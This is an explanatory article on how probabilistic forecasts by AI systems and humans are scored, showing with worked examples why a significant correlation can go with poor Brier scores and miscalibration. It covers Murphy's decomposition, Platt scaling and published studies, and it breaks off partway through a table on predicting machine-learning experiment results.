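# When a Significant Correlation Is Not a Useful Forecast: How AI and Human Forecasters Are Scored

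## What is compared when an AI is said to forecast as well as people?

Probabilistic forecasting means assigning a probability to an event before its outcome is known. Weather services do this for rain, and meteorologists worked out much of the math for scoring such forecasts. Other people forecast elections, wars and prices on public forecasting sites and on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer such questions with a probability. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) states flatly that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as which party will win the next election. Whether he is right depends a good deal on which humans the AI is compared with and how the forecasts were scored.

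Forecasts can correlate significantly with outcomes and still be very inaccurate. Suppose a forecaster faces 200 questions, each asking whether the head of a particular company will leave the job within a year. The forecaster puts 80% on 50 of the companies and 40% on the other 150. Twenty heads leave, ten from the first group (20%) and ten from the second (about 7%). The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.19. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that large would turn up in fewer than one in a hundred such sets of questions, so it is statistically significant by the usual convention. But the forecasts add up to 100 expected departures, and only 20 occurred. Someone who knew nothing about the companies and put 10% on each would have done far better.

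Meteorologists have long known that forecasts can correlate perfectly with what happens and still be biased. EUMeTrain's *Correlation coefficient*, a training page for weather forecasters, explains this.

### Questions, answers and base rates

A yes/no question names an event and usually a deadline. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives real examples, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether US health authorities will report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. A forecast is a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer will be yes, and it must be made before the answer is known.

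A forecasting question resolves when its answer is settled. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, the platform settles the answer and pays the winning traders. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) takes half its questions from markets and forecasting sites and generates the rest from databases. One database question asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, and a program finds the answer in the latest data. Market questions can stay open for years, so until they resolve, ForecastBench scores forecasts on them by their distance from the human crowd's forecast of the day before. Part of a ForecastBench score can therefore measure agreement with people rather than with events.

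The base rate is the share of questions in a set that turn out yes. For the 200 companies it is 10%. Whoever picks the questions also sets the base rate, which greatly affects the score.

### The Brier score

The most common score comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In its modern form it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

where p is the forecast, y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and N is the number of questions. Suppose a forecaster puts 70% on rain. If it rains, the score for that question is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always says 50% gets exactly 0.25, because the error is a half whatever happens. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes.

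Here is the score of the forecaster with the 200 companies:

| Forecast | Questions | Yes | No | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64 = 26 |
| 40% | 150 | 10 | 140 | 10 × 0.36 + 140 × 0.16 = 26 |
| Total | 200 | 20 | 180 | 52 |

Dividing 52 by 200 gives 0.26. That is slightly worse than saying 50% every time, which takes no knowledge at all.

Forecasting 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is much worse than forecasting 10% every time when 10% of the questions resolve yes. If the base rate is b, a constant forecast of b has an error of (1 − b)² on the yes questions and b² on the no questions. The average is b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b), which is 0.09 when b = 0.1. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to a 5% base rate, where the constant forecast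 scores 0.0475. So a Brier score of 0.09 could be good on one set of questions and poor on another. On the roughly 1,500 recent Polymarket questions that Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave to several language models in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, the constant forecast scores 0.216. A model has to score below that, not just below 0.25, to improve on a forecast that ignores the content of the questions.

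The Brier skill score builds the comparison in:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one that matches the reference gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. With the base rate as reference, the company forecaster gets 1 − 0.26/0.09, or about −1.9. An easier reference can make a forecaster look better. A different forecaster with a Brier score of 0.075 on the same companies would have a skill of 0.70 against always saying 50%, but 0.17 against the base rate. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would be too impressed. The base rate is a slightly harsh reference, though, since nobody knows it exactly until the outcomes are known. *Forecast verification*, a website that meteorologists maintain, warns that the skill score is unstable on small sets, and that rarer events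 need larger ones.

Wrongly settled questions also limit how good a measured score can get. Paleka and colleagues point to mistaken settlements on Polymarket and to an error rate of 1 to 5% when researchers let an AI search tool settle the questions. At that error rate, a forecaster who knew the truth every time would score 0.01 to 0.05 instead of 0.

### Which people?

"As well as people" can refer to very different opponents. The weakest is usually one ordinary person, but very few comparisons use one. In ForecastBench, "the public" means 500 people whom the researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each person had an hour to answer 20 questions. About 49 people answered each question, and the researchers scored the median (middle) forecast.

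A group's combined forecast has an advantage over its members' individual forecasts. Suppose three people put 90%, 60% and 30% on an event, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their average forecast, 60%, scores 0.16. Because the score squares the errors, an averaged forecast can never score worse than its members do on average. The median is not guaranteed to do this, but it tends to do well for the same reason. So the median of 49 amateurs is harder to beat than a typical amateur. A crowd forecast on a site such as Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of trading, is usually even harder to beat, since its members chose to take part and can update their forecasts when the news changes.

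Superforecasters are people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, originally those of the Good Judgment Project. Metaculus calls its equivalent Pro Forecasters. ForecastBench uses the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is a stronger benchmark than a single superforecaster. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 of them and gave them nine days. About halfway through, the participants could read one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss them. On average eight people answered each question, though some questions had as few as three.

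A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, thought it unfair to compare one AI model with a crowd of superforecasters, and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd with a crowd. This is a good objection if the question is whether a machine is as skilled as a person, but a weaker one if the question is where to get the best forecast. Metaculus makes both of the suggested kinds of comparison. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots, and also ranks the Pros and bots individually.

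The human forecasts used for comparison can also be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so newer AI systems have never answered the same questions as the superforecasters. To compare them, the institute estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the Brier scores. It acknowledges in a July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time".

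The last benchmark is a market price, which is often very hard to beat. If a contract that pays one dollar on a yes trades at 35 cents, people read that as a forecast of 35%. Traders can lose money by being wrong, and the price responds to news until the market closes. By then it is often so close to the actual outcome that no forecaster working a month earlier could match it. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore uses two prices from the Manifold market: the final one, and the last one from before the date at which each model's training data ends. Only the second reflects roughly the same news the model had. Paleka and colleagues point out that an AI that can look up the price can simply copy it, in which case a tie with the market is no evidence of the AI's own forecasting skill.

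### What the AI consists of

The simplest AI forecaster is a language model that gets a question and outputs a number. Li and colleagues test models this way, without search or background material. Karger and colleagues test this setup and six others. In some, the model also gets instructions for reasoning through the question, recent news articles, or the human crowd's forecast. In another, three models each answer under three different sets of instructions, and the researchers combine the nine forecasts into one.

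The systems that compete for the top places are more elaborate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the system from the company Cassi AI first breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries, then retrieves material and filters out whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models make forecasts from what remains, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. Builders call this supporting software a scaffold or a harness. Many also average several runs of the same model, which gives a machine some of the advantage a crowd has over its members. According to the Metaculus synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), the winners of its autumn 2025 bot tournament made about 28 model calls per question. Some builders finish with recalibration, which shifts the probabilities up or down using a formula fitted to past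 results.

A claim about a bare model is different from a claim about a system built around that model, even when both are called GPT or Claude. And if researchers recalibrate the machine's forecasts but not the crowd's, the comparison is not like for like.

### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, the forecaster answers before anyone knows the outcome. ForecastBench, for example, releases new questions every two weeks, gives AI teams 24 hours to answer, and keeps a new system off its main leaderboard for 50 days while results come in. But a builder who changes a system today may not learn for months whether the change helped, and nobody can rerun last quarter's live test with the old version.

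A backtest uses questions whose answers are already known, but is meant to show the forecaster only information from before the answers came out. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a large one, which the company built to develop its own system. It has 1,907 resolved questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages saved before the answer came out. The AI is given a pretend date, searches the saved pages and makes a forecast. A full run costs about $2,000 and produces a score within hours, on the same questions as the previous version.

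The weakness is that answers can leak, sometimes subtly. Paleka and colleagues imagine a tester in 2025 who reuses a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the tester already has the answer can infer that it is no, without knowing anything about her health, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search engines also leak later information. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because the engine ranks old pages using information gathered since the pandemic.

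Saved pages and strict cutoff dates solve part of this problem, and a careful backtest may well be the better way to compare two versions of one system. But when a system is compared with people, any leak helps only the machine, because the human forecasts in a backtest were generally made before the event. FutureSearch itself treats live tournaments as the definitive test.

### Five measures

Correlation measures how closely higher forecasts go with yes answers, and it is the only one of these measures that makes the company forecaster look competent. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. The company forecaster is poorly calibrated, since only 20% of the events it put at 80% happened. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the forecasts. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, averaged over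 the questions. The forecaster's log score on the 200 companies is 0.74, against 0.69 for always saying 50% (lower is better). Decision value is what somebody gains by acting with the forecasts rather than without them, so it depends on how much a false alarm and a missed departure would each harm that person.

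## What does a significant correlation show, and what does it leave out?

The correlation coefficient, r, is a number between −1 and 1. For yes/no questions, it measures how much higher the average forecast was on questions that turned out yes than on those that turned out no, relative to how much the forecasts vary.

r = (mean forecast on yes questions − mean forecast on no questions) × s_y ÷ s_p

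Here s_p is the standard deviation of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, and s_y is the standard deviation of the outcomes. When the base rate is b, s_y equals √(b(1 − b)). The formula is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, rearranged for outcomes that can only be 1 or 0.

Correlation does not measure whether forecasts are near the right level. Suppose 20 of 100 questions turn out yes, and a forecaster puts 2% on each of those 20 and 1% on each of the other 80. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, but the Brier score is 0.192, which is worse than the 0.16 from saying 20% every time. A reader who knew that 2% meant yes and 1% meant no could predict every outcome, but the forecasts taken at face value imply only about one yes in 100 questions.

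### Two forecasters with the same correlation

A milder case is more realistic. Again, 20 of 100 questions turn out yes, but now the questions fall into two groups of 50, with 5 yes outcomes in the first group and 15 in the second. Forecaster A puts 10% on every question in the first group and 30% on every question in the second. Forecaster B puts 30% on the first group and 90% on the second.

A's forecasts average 25% on questions that resolved yes and 18.75% on questions that resolved no, a gap of 0.0625. The standard deviation is 0.1 for A's forecasts and 0.4 for the outcomes, so r = 0.0625 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 0.25. B's forecasts are three times A's, which triples both the gap and the standard deviation of the forecasts, so B's correlation is also 0.25.

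| Forecaster | First 50 (5 yes) | Second 50 (15 yes) | Sum of squared errors | Brier score | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 4.5 + 10.5 = 15 | 0.150 | 0.25 |
| B | 30% | 90% | 6.5 + 28.5 = 35 | 0.350 | 0.25 |
| Always the base rate | 20% | 20% | 5 + 11 = 16 | 0.160 | undefined |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5 + 12.5 = 25 | 0.250 | undefined |

The last two rows have no correlation because a constant forecast has no spread, which would make the formula divide by zero. Both beat B easily. Even A, which is perfectly calibrated on these questions, improves on the base rate by only about 6%.

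### What the p-value tests

The standard test gives a correlation of 0.25 over 100 questions a p-value of about 0.012. (The test statistic is r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)), where r is the correlation and n is the number of questions. Here it is 2.56.) The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the forecasts had no connection with the outcomes. It can also be estimated by scattering the 20 yes answers at random over the 100 questions many times. About 2.3% of the time, 15 or more of them land in the same group. The two figures differ because the standard test is an approximation, but both are under the conventional 5%.

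A and B have each shown that the link between their forecasts and the outcomes is probably not zero. According to the American Statistical Association's principles in *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), a p-value is not the probability that chance alone produced the data, so B's p-value of 0.012 does not mean that B has a 1.2% chance of being unskilled. A p-value also does not measure how large or important an effect is, since even a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough.

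The arithmetic for correlations is easy to lay out:

| Number of questions | Smallest correlation with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |

An AI system can answer 10,000 questions in an afternoon, so a study of AI forecasters can find a significant correlation that would be too small to detect in a typical human tournament. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate. With r = 0.25 over 100 questions, a rough 95% interval for the true correlation runs from 0.06 to 0.43, or from nearly useless to quite good.

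The test also assumes that the questions are independent, and forecasting questions often aren't. Paleka and colleagues note that the result of the 2024 US presidential election affected the answers to many questions about 2025. They also reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 come from a single database of armed conflicts. If the 100 questions above covered only 25 situations, each asked about in four ways with the same answer, the effective sample size would be 25, and the same correlation of 0.25 would have a p-value of about 0.23.

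A significant correlation can also come from knowing only how often each type of event happens. Suppose the first 50 questions ask whether various mergers will collapse, and the other 50 ask whether various court appeals will succeed. A could produce the forecasts in the table by knowing only that about 10% of mergers collapse and about 30% of appeals succeed. A gives every merger the same number and cannot tell a shaky one from a safe one. Knowing the two rates is real knowledge, and it improves the Brier score, but a reader who sees "r = 0.25, p = 0.01" will probably assume that A can tell which individual cases are more likely to happen. *Forecast verification* warns that pooling dissimilar cases can make some measures overstate skill. A simple check is to compute the correlation separately within each type of question.

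### Rank correlation and AUC

Some researchers use measures based only on order instead of ordinary correlation. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each number with its rank and then computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. A lecture hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, gives the example of the numbers 2, 9, 189, 3, 21 and 7. The 189 becomes first place, so one extreme value can no longer dominate the result. But ranking discards even more information about the level of the forecasts. On the 100 questions, A and B again tie at 0.25.

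AUC, short for "area under the curve", is more common in work on AI. It is the probability that a randomly chosen yes question got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no question, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The yes question has the higher forecast in 675 of them, the two forecasts tie in 750, and the no question has the higher forecast in 175. The AUC is therefore (675 + 375)/1,600 = 0.656 for both A and B. A forecaster who put 51% on the first group and 52% on the second would have the same AUC and a Brier score of 0.258.

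Something close to B turns up in real data. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tests four language models on whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek's model ranked the trials well above chance, with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.80 over six runs on a subset of 150. The paper is an audit of leakage, so some of this ranking ability may be memory of how the trials ended. Even so, the model's Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 for the base rate, because it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and such an answer gets the maximum penalty when it is wrong.

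Weather forecasters deal with this by reporting both kinds of measure. *Forecast verification* describes the area under the curve as a measure of potential usefulness, and recommends pairing it with a reliability diagram, which plots stated probabilities against observed frequencies. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* includes both among its core measures for probability forecasts.

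### Murphy's identity

How much a forecaster loses by having the wrong level can be worked out exactly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy did so in 1988, for skill scores based on squared error, of which the Brier skill score is one. Write p̄ for the average forecast and ȳ for the base rate. The mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes equals the square of the average difference plus the variance of the differences, so

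Brier score = (p̄ − ȳ)² + s_p² + s_y² − 2 r s_p s_y

The Brier score of always giving the base rate is s_y². Dividing by that and subtracting the result from 1 gives the skill score against the base rate:

skill = 2 r (s_p/s_y) − (s_p/s_y)² − ((p̄ − ȳ)/s_y)²

Completing the square in the terms that contain s_p/s_y then gives Murphy's identity:

skill = r² − (r − s_p/s_y)² − ((p̄ − ȳ)/s_y)²

The identity calculates skill by subtracting two penalties from the squared correlation, r². The first is for having the wrong spread, which Murphy called conditional bias, and the second is for having the wrong average, which he called unconditional bias. Neither penalty can be negative, so skill is never more than r².

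| | r² | Spread penalty | Average penalty | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0625 | (0.25 − 0.25)² = 0 | (0/0.4)² = 0 | 0.0625 |
| B | 0.0625 | (0.25 − 0.75)² = 0.25 | (0.4/0.4)² = 1 | −1.1875 |

The direct calculation for B, 1 − 0.350/0.160, also gives −1.1875. Most of B's loss comes from forecasting 60% on average when only 20% of the events happened, and the rest from overconfidence about the difference between the groups.

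The spread penalty is zero when the spread of the forecasts is r times the spread of the outcomes, where r is the correlation between the two. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.25 should therefore make forecasts with only a quarter of the spread of the outcomes. A wider spread is justified only when the correlation is higher.

We can also use the identity to calculate how much the tiny correlations in the earlier table could improve the Brier score. Over 10,000 questions, a correlation of 0.02 is significant, but its square is 0.0004. With a base rate of 20%, a correlation of that size could lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15994 at best.

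Murphy (1988) concluded that the decomposition documents "fundamental deficiencies in the correlation coefficient as a measure of performance". The economists Mincer and Zarnowitz had come close to the same result in 1969, when they split the squared error into a mean component, a slope component and a residual, according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026). In *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, Murphy (1995) judged that these coefficients alone cannot support firm conclusions about how good a forecaster is. The WMO standard calls for forecasting centers to report all three terms of Murphy's decomposition, with an estimate of statistical significance for each, when they predict the sea temperatures that mark El Niño.

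### The case for correlation

The same identity supports a serious defense of correlation. If someone else can correct the mistakes behind both penalties, r² measures what is left after the correction. Dividing each of B's forecasts by three gives A's without adding information about any question, so on this view B's forecasts are as informative as A's but badly scaled.

Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, point out that for models of river flow, r² is the maximum skill a model could reach if its average and spread were right. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, recommend a score built on correlation for comparing solar power forecasts, because some forecasters tune for the smallest squared error and others for the smallest absolute error, and a squared-error score is unfair to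 the second group. They took 32,400 versions of a forecasting model and picked out the best ones by each measure of error. The two sets got 36.1% and 33.7% on the usual skill score. On the correlation-based score they got 36.4% and 36.1%, because the two sets of forecasts contained nearly the same information.

Mayer and Yang acknowledge that heavily biased forecasts also score well, so they call the result potential skill. That potential may go unrealized for years. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) examined a weather model's forecasts for one to ten days ahead. Beyond about four days, the model's actual skill was well below what the correlation implied, mainly because its forecasts, like B's, were overconfident and kept showing weather features that nobody could predict that far ahead.

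A ranking is also enough for some uses. An inspector who has time to visit 50 of 100 factories, and wants to find the 20 with a fault, should visit the 50 with the highest forecasts. With either A's or B's list, the inspector finds 15 of the 20, compared with an average of ten from picking at random. But if the inspector has to decide how many factories are worth visiting, B's list is a bad guide, since it implies that 60 of the 100 have a fault.

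### Platt scaling

Dividing by three works for B, but linear corrections can go wrong. Subtracting 40 points from each of B's forecasts would fix the average, for instance, but it would turn 30% into −10%. Platt scaling avoids this by working with the logarithm of the odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The method multiplies the logit by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back to a probability, which always falls between 0 and 1:

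logit(new forecast) = a × logit(old forecast) + b

An a below 1 moves forecasts toward 50%, an a above 1 moves them toward 0% or 100%, and a negative b lowers them all. The values of a and b are the ones that would have given the best log score on past questions with known answers. For B they are a = 0.44 and b = −1.82, which turn a 30% forecast into 10% and a 90% forecast into 30%.

On the cancer trials, Platt scaling cut the DeepSeek model's Brier score from 0.223, which was worse than the base rate, to 0.148, which was clearly better. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies the method to seven language models that gave probabilities about scientific evidence. For the four models without special training, the Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102, while their ability to rank barely changed. For the three specially trained models, it fell by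 at most 0.007. After the same correction, the best of the specially trained models scored 0.171 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.200. Rescaling can't close this remaining gap, because it comes from a difference in what the models can tell apart.

The values of a and b have to come from past results on questions like the new ones. Suppose B keeps dividing its forecasts by three after moving to a new subject, where its original forecasts happen to be well calibrated. Of 50 questions it puts at 30%, 15 turn out yes, and of 50 it puts at 90%, 45 do. The original forecasts would score 0.150, but the divided forecasts score 0.350. Dividing by three worsens B's score on the new questions by as much as it improved it on the old ones.

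Published attempts show the same risk on a smaller scale. Language models often hedge toward 50%, so a natural fix is to push their forecasts toward 0% or 100%. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that Platt scaling worked best of the corrections it compared, with the largest gains on forecasts of 20 to 40% and 60 to 80%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a fixed, borrowed setting (a = √3 and b = 0), which turns 70% into 81%, without fitting it to its own forecasts. The Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, and the forecasts for a question and its opposite became less consistent with each other.

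Careful builders fit the correction by type of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a shared a and b for ForecastBench, plus a separate adjustment for each of the benchmark's nine question sources. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) fits only on questions that resolved before the one being forecast, and blends a general correction with one for that type of question. The type-specific correction gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of past questions of that type, so it reaches half the weight at 50 questions. That seems about right given how noisy such data are. When 15 of 50 events happen, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%.

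The defense of correlation is weaker for world events than for solar power because there are far fewer results for fitting a correction. A solar forecaster who issues a number every 15 minutes has about 35,000 results after a year. Someone who forecasts coups or chief executives' departures may have a few dozen, and the model has probably been replaced by the time there are more. Measuring a correction's benefit on the same questions used to fit it also overstates that benefit. If A is really B after a correction fitted to these 100 questions, A's 0.150 is too favorable for this reason. A standard precaution, leaving out each forecast in turn while fitting, can fail. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* acknowledges that forecasts made on other dates for the same question can stay in the fitting data, which may make its estimates optimistic.

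### Correlation with what?

So far r has meant the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. A study of AI forecasters may instead report the correlation between the AI's forecasts and people's forecasts, or between the AI's forecasts and a market price. All three are numbers between −1 and 1 with p-values, so they are easy to confuse.

A high correlation with people's forecasts means that the AI tends to give higher probabilities to the events people consider more likely. Where people are wrong, agreeing with them doesn't make the AI more accurate. Some developers train for this agreement. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) trains its correction on human forecasts as well as on outcomes. Human forecasts provide a signal before the outcomes are known, but the paper notes that the correction may inherit the forecasting platforms' slant toward politics and economics.

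Correlation with a market price is a more demanding test, since the price is usually a good forecast, but it still doesn't measure whether the forecasts are at the right level. If A's forecasts were the market prices, B's would have a correlation of exactly 1 with the market but a Brier score more than twice as bad.

One of the three kinds can also produce another. Suppose a market's prices have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes, and an AI's forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with the prices but contain no other information about the outcomes. The AI's correlation with the outcomes will be about 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Over 100 questions, that has a p-value below one in a million, even though it comes entirely from the traders' knowledge. Paleka and colleagues give a real question on which this could happen. Since May 2023, people on the Manifold market had been betting on whether an AI would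 win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons in public. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the AI the past prices openly and scoring it on how much it improves on them.

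## Where have correlations been offered as evidence that AI can predict?

### Survey experiments

The best-known figure is a correlation of 0.85 from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to see different messages and then ask everyone the same questions. A message's treatment effect is the difference it makes to the average answer. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer after seeing each message, and calculated effects from the simulated answers. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which equaled or beat human forecasters.

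The version that *Nature* published in July 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't fully explain it. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, predicting them to be about twice their real size, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology.

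A factor of two is a large error. If a message moves opinion by 3 points and the model predicts 6, it is off by 3 points, the same error as predicting no effect. Murphy's identity applies to effect sizes as well as probabilities. If the predictions correlate at 0.85 with the real effects but have twice their spread, r² is 0.72 and the spread penalty is (0.85 − 2)² = 1.32. Skill is then −0.60, so the squared error is 60% larger than from predicting the average effect every time.

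Under the same assumption, multiplying each prediction's distance from the average by 0.85 ÷ 2, or about 0.43, and correcting the average brings skill back up to 0.72. Hundreds of past experiments are available for estimating the correction, far more past cases than most forecasters of world events have.

A campaign with ten draft messages and money to test three could reasonably let GPT-4 choose which three. The campaign should not use GPT-4's raw predictions to decide how many people to recruit. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so planning for an effect twice as large as the real one means recruiting a quarter of the people required. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

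Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, reported a similar result from a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effect sizes was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. It was only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous model from the same company, so a correlation from one model is poor evidence about another. The 0.89 also doesn't show that GPT-4's forecasts were the right size, because doubling every forecast would leave the correlation unchanged.

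### Pooling different studies

The 0.85 correlation also combines effects from 70 experiments, and pooling can produce a high correlation even when the predictions are useless within every study. The invented example below has two studies of four messages each, with effects in percentage points.

| Study | Actual effects | Predicted effects | Correlation within the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 0 |
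| 2 | 9, 9, 11, 11 | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 |

Over all eight messages, the correlation is 16/17, or 0.94. The predictions are right that messages in the second study have much larger effects than those in the first, but they contain no other information. They would help someone decide which of the two topics is easier to move people on, but someone choosing among the four messages in study 2 would do as well picking at random. This is the merger-and-appeals problem from the previous section, but with effect sizes, the differences between studies can be so large that they outweigh everything else in the correlation.

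It is hard to say how much of the 0.85 comes from pooling, with only about seven effects per experiment. The *Nature* paper's second archive is probably a closer test of choosing among messages. It has 606 effects, about 40 per study, from 15 megastudies, which are experiments that test many treatments side by side. The correlations there were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Pooling may not be the only reason for the difference, since treatments in a megastudy often have small and similar effects, which are hard for anyone to rank.

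### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A researcher who simulates a new experiment can't check the predicted effect, because nobody has run the experiment yet. A common substitute is to check whether the simulated answers resemble real people's answers, but a simulation can do well on this check and still get the effect wrong. Suppose real people average 60 on a 100-point scale without a message and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 61 and 60 is within two points both times, but it predicts that the message lowers the average. Another that gives 40 and 42 is 20 points off both times, but it predicts the effect exactly.

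Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured how often this matters. They used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries that tested 11 climate messages and exercises. Three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received the profiles of real participants and predicted each person's climate beliefs, support for climate policy and climate action, on scales of 0 to 100. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two simple regression models to human data.

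| | Average error on a person's answers | Average error on treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0 and 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models were about 7% worse than the regressions on the answers and more than twice as bad on the effects. The regressions learned from real participants, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the language models. But the regressions' advantage barely shows in the first column, the one a researcher could check.

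Tuning the simulation for realism mostly made its predictions of effects worse. Li and Ji chose among prompts by looking only at the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The prompt they selected, which included examples from similar respondents, lowered the error on answers for all three models. But it raised the error on effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, and for Claude's predictions of climate action that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt they did not select had the model reason from values to beliefs to norms, and it reduced the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations.

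Li and Ji also ranked countries by both kinds of error. The rank correlation was 0.10 (p = 0.026), which is statistically significant but almost useless. Of the ten countries where GPT's simulated answers were most realistic, three were also among the ten where its effects were most accurate, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

One problem is that the models link belief and behavior too tightly. The correlation between climate belief and climate action was 0.11 among the real participants, 0.39 in GPT's simulated data, and 0.75 with the values-to-norms prompt. Larger and newer models may well have smaller errors, but a realistic control group would still be weak evidence that they predict the effects correctly.

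The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate small groups making foreign-policy decisions, some as equals and some advising a leader. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The three tasks tested well-known biases, such as people taking more risks when a choice mentions losses, so a psychology student could probably have predicted most of the directions.

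Zhu and colleagues suggest using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people, which seems sensible. They also added simulated answers to a human sample that overrepresented certain groups, and used the human answers to measure the simulation's bias. This sometimes improved the estimate of the effect.

### Ideas for machine-learning experiments

Researchers who train AI models also have more ideas than they have time to test. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a data-science site, then make each change and train the result. Five models were shown the current code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. After the researchers dropped failed runs and unusable answers, 269 ideas remained. They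 divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task, so that errors in taxi fares, measured in dollars, would not dominate the results.

| Model | R² | Right direction | Top-ranked idea's gain, as a share of the best idea's | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% | 0.72 |
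| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% | 0.72 |
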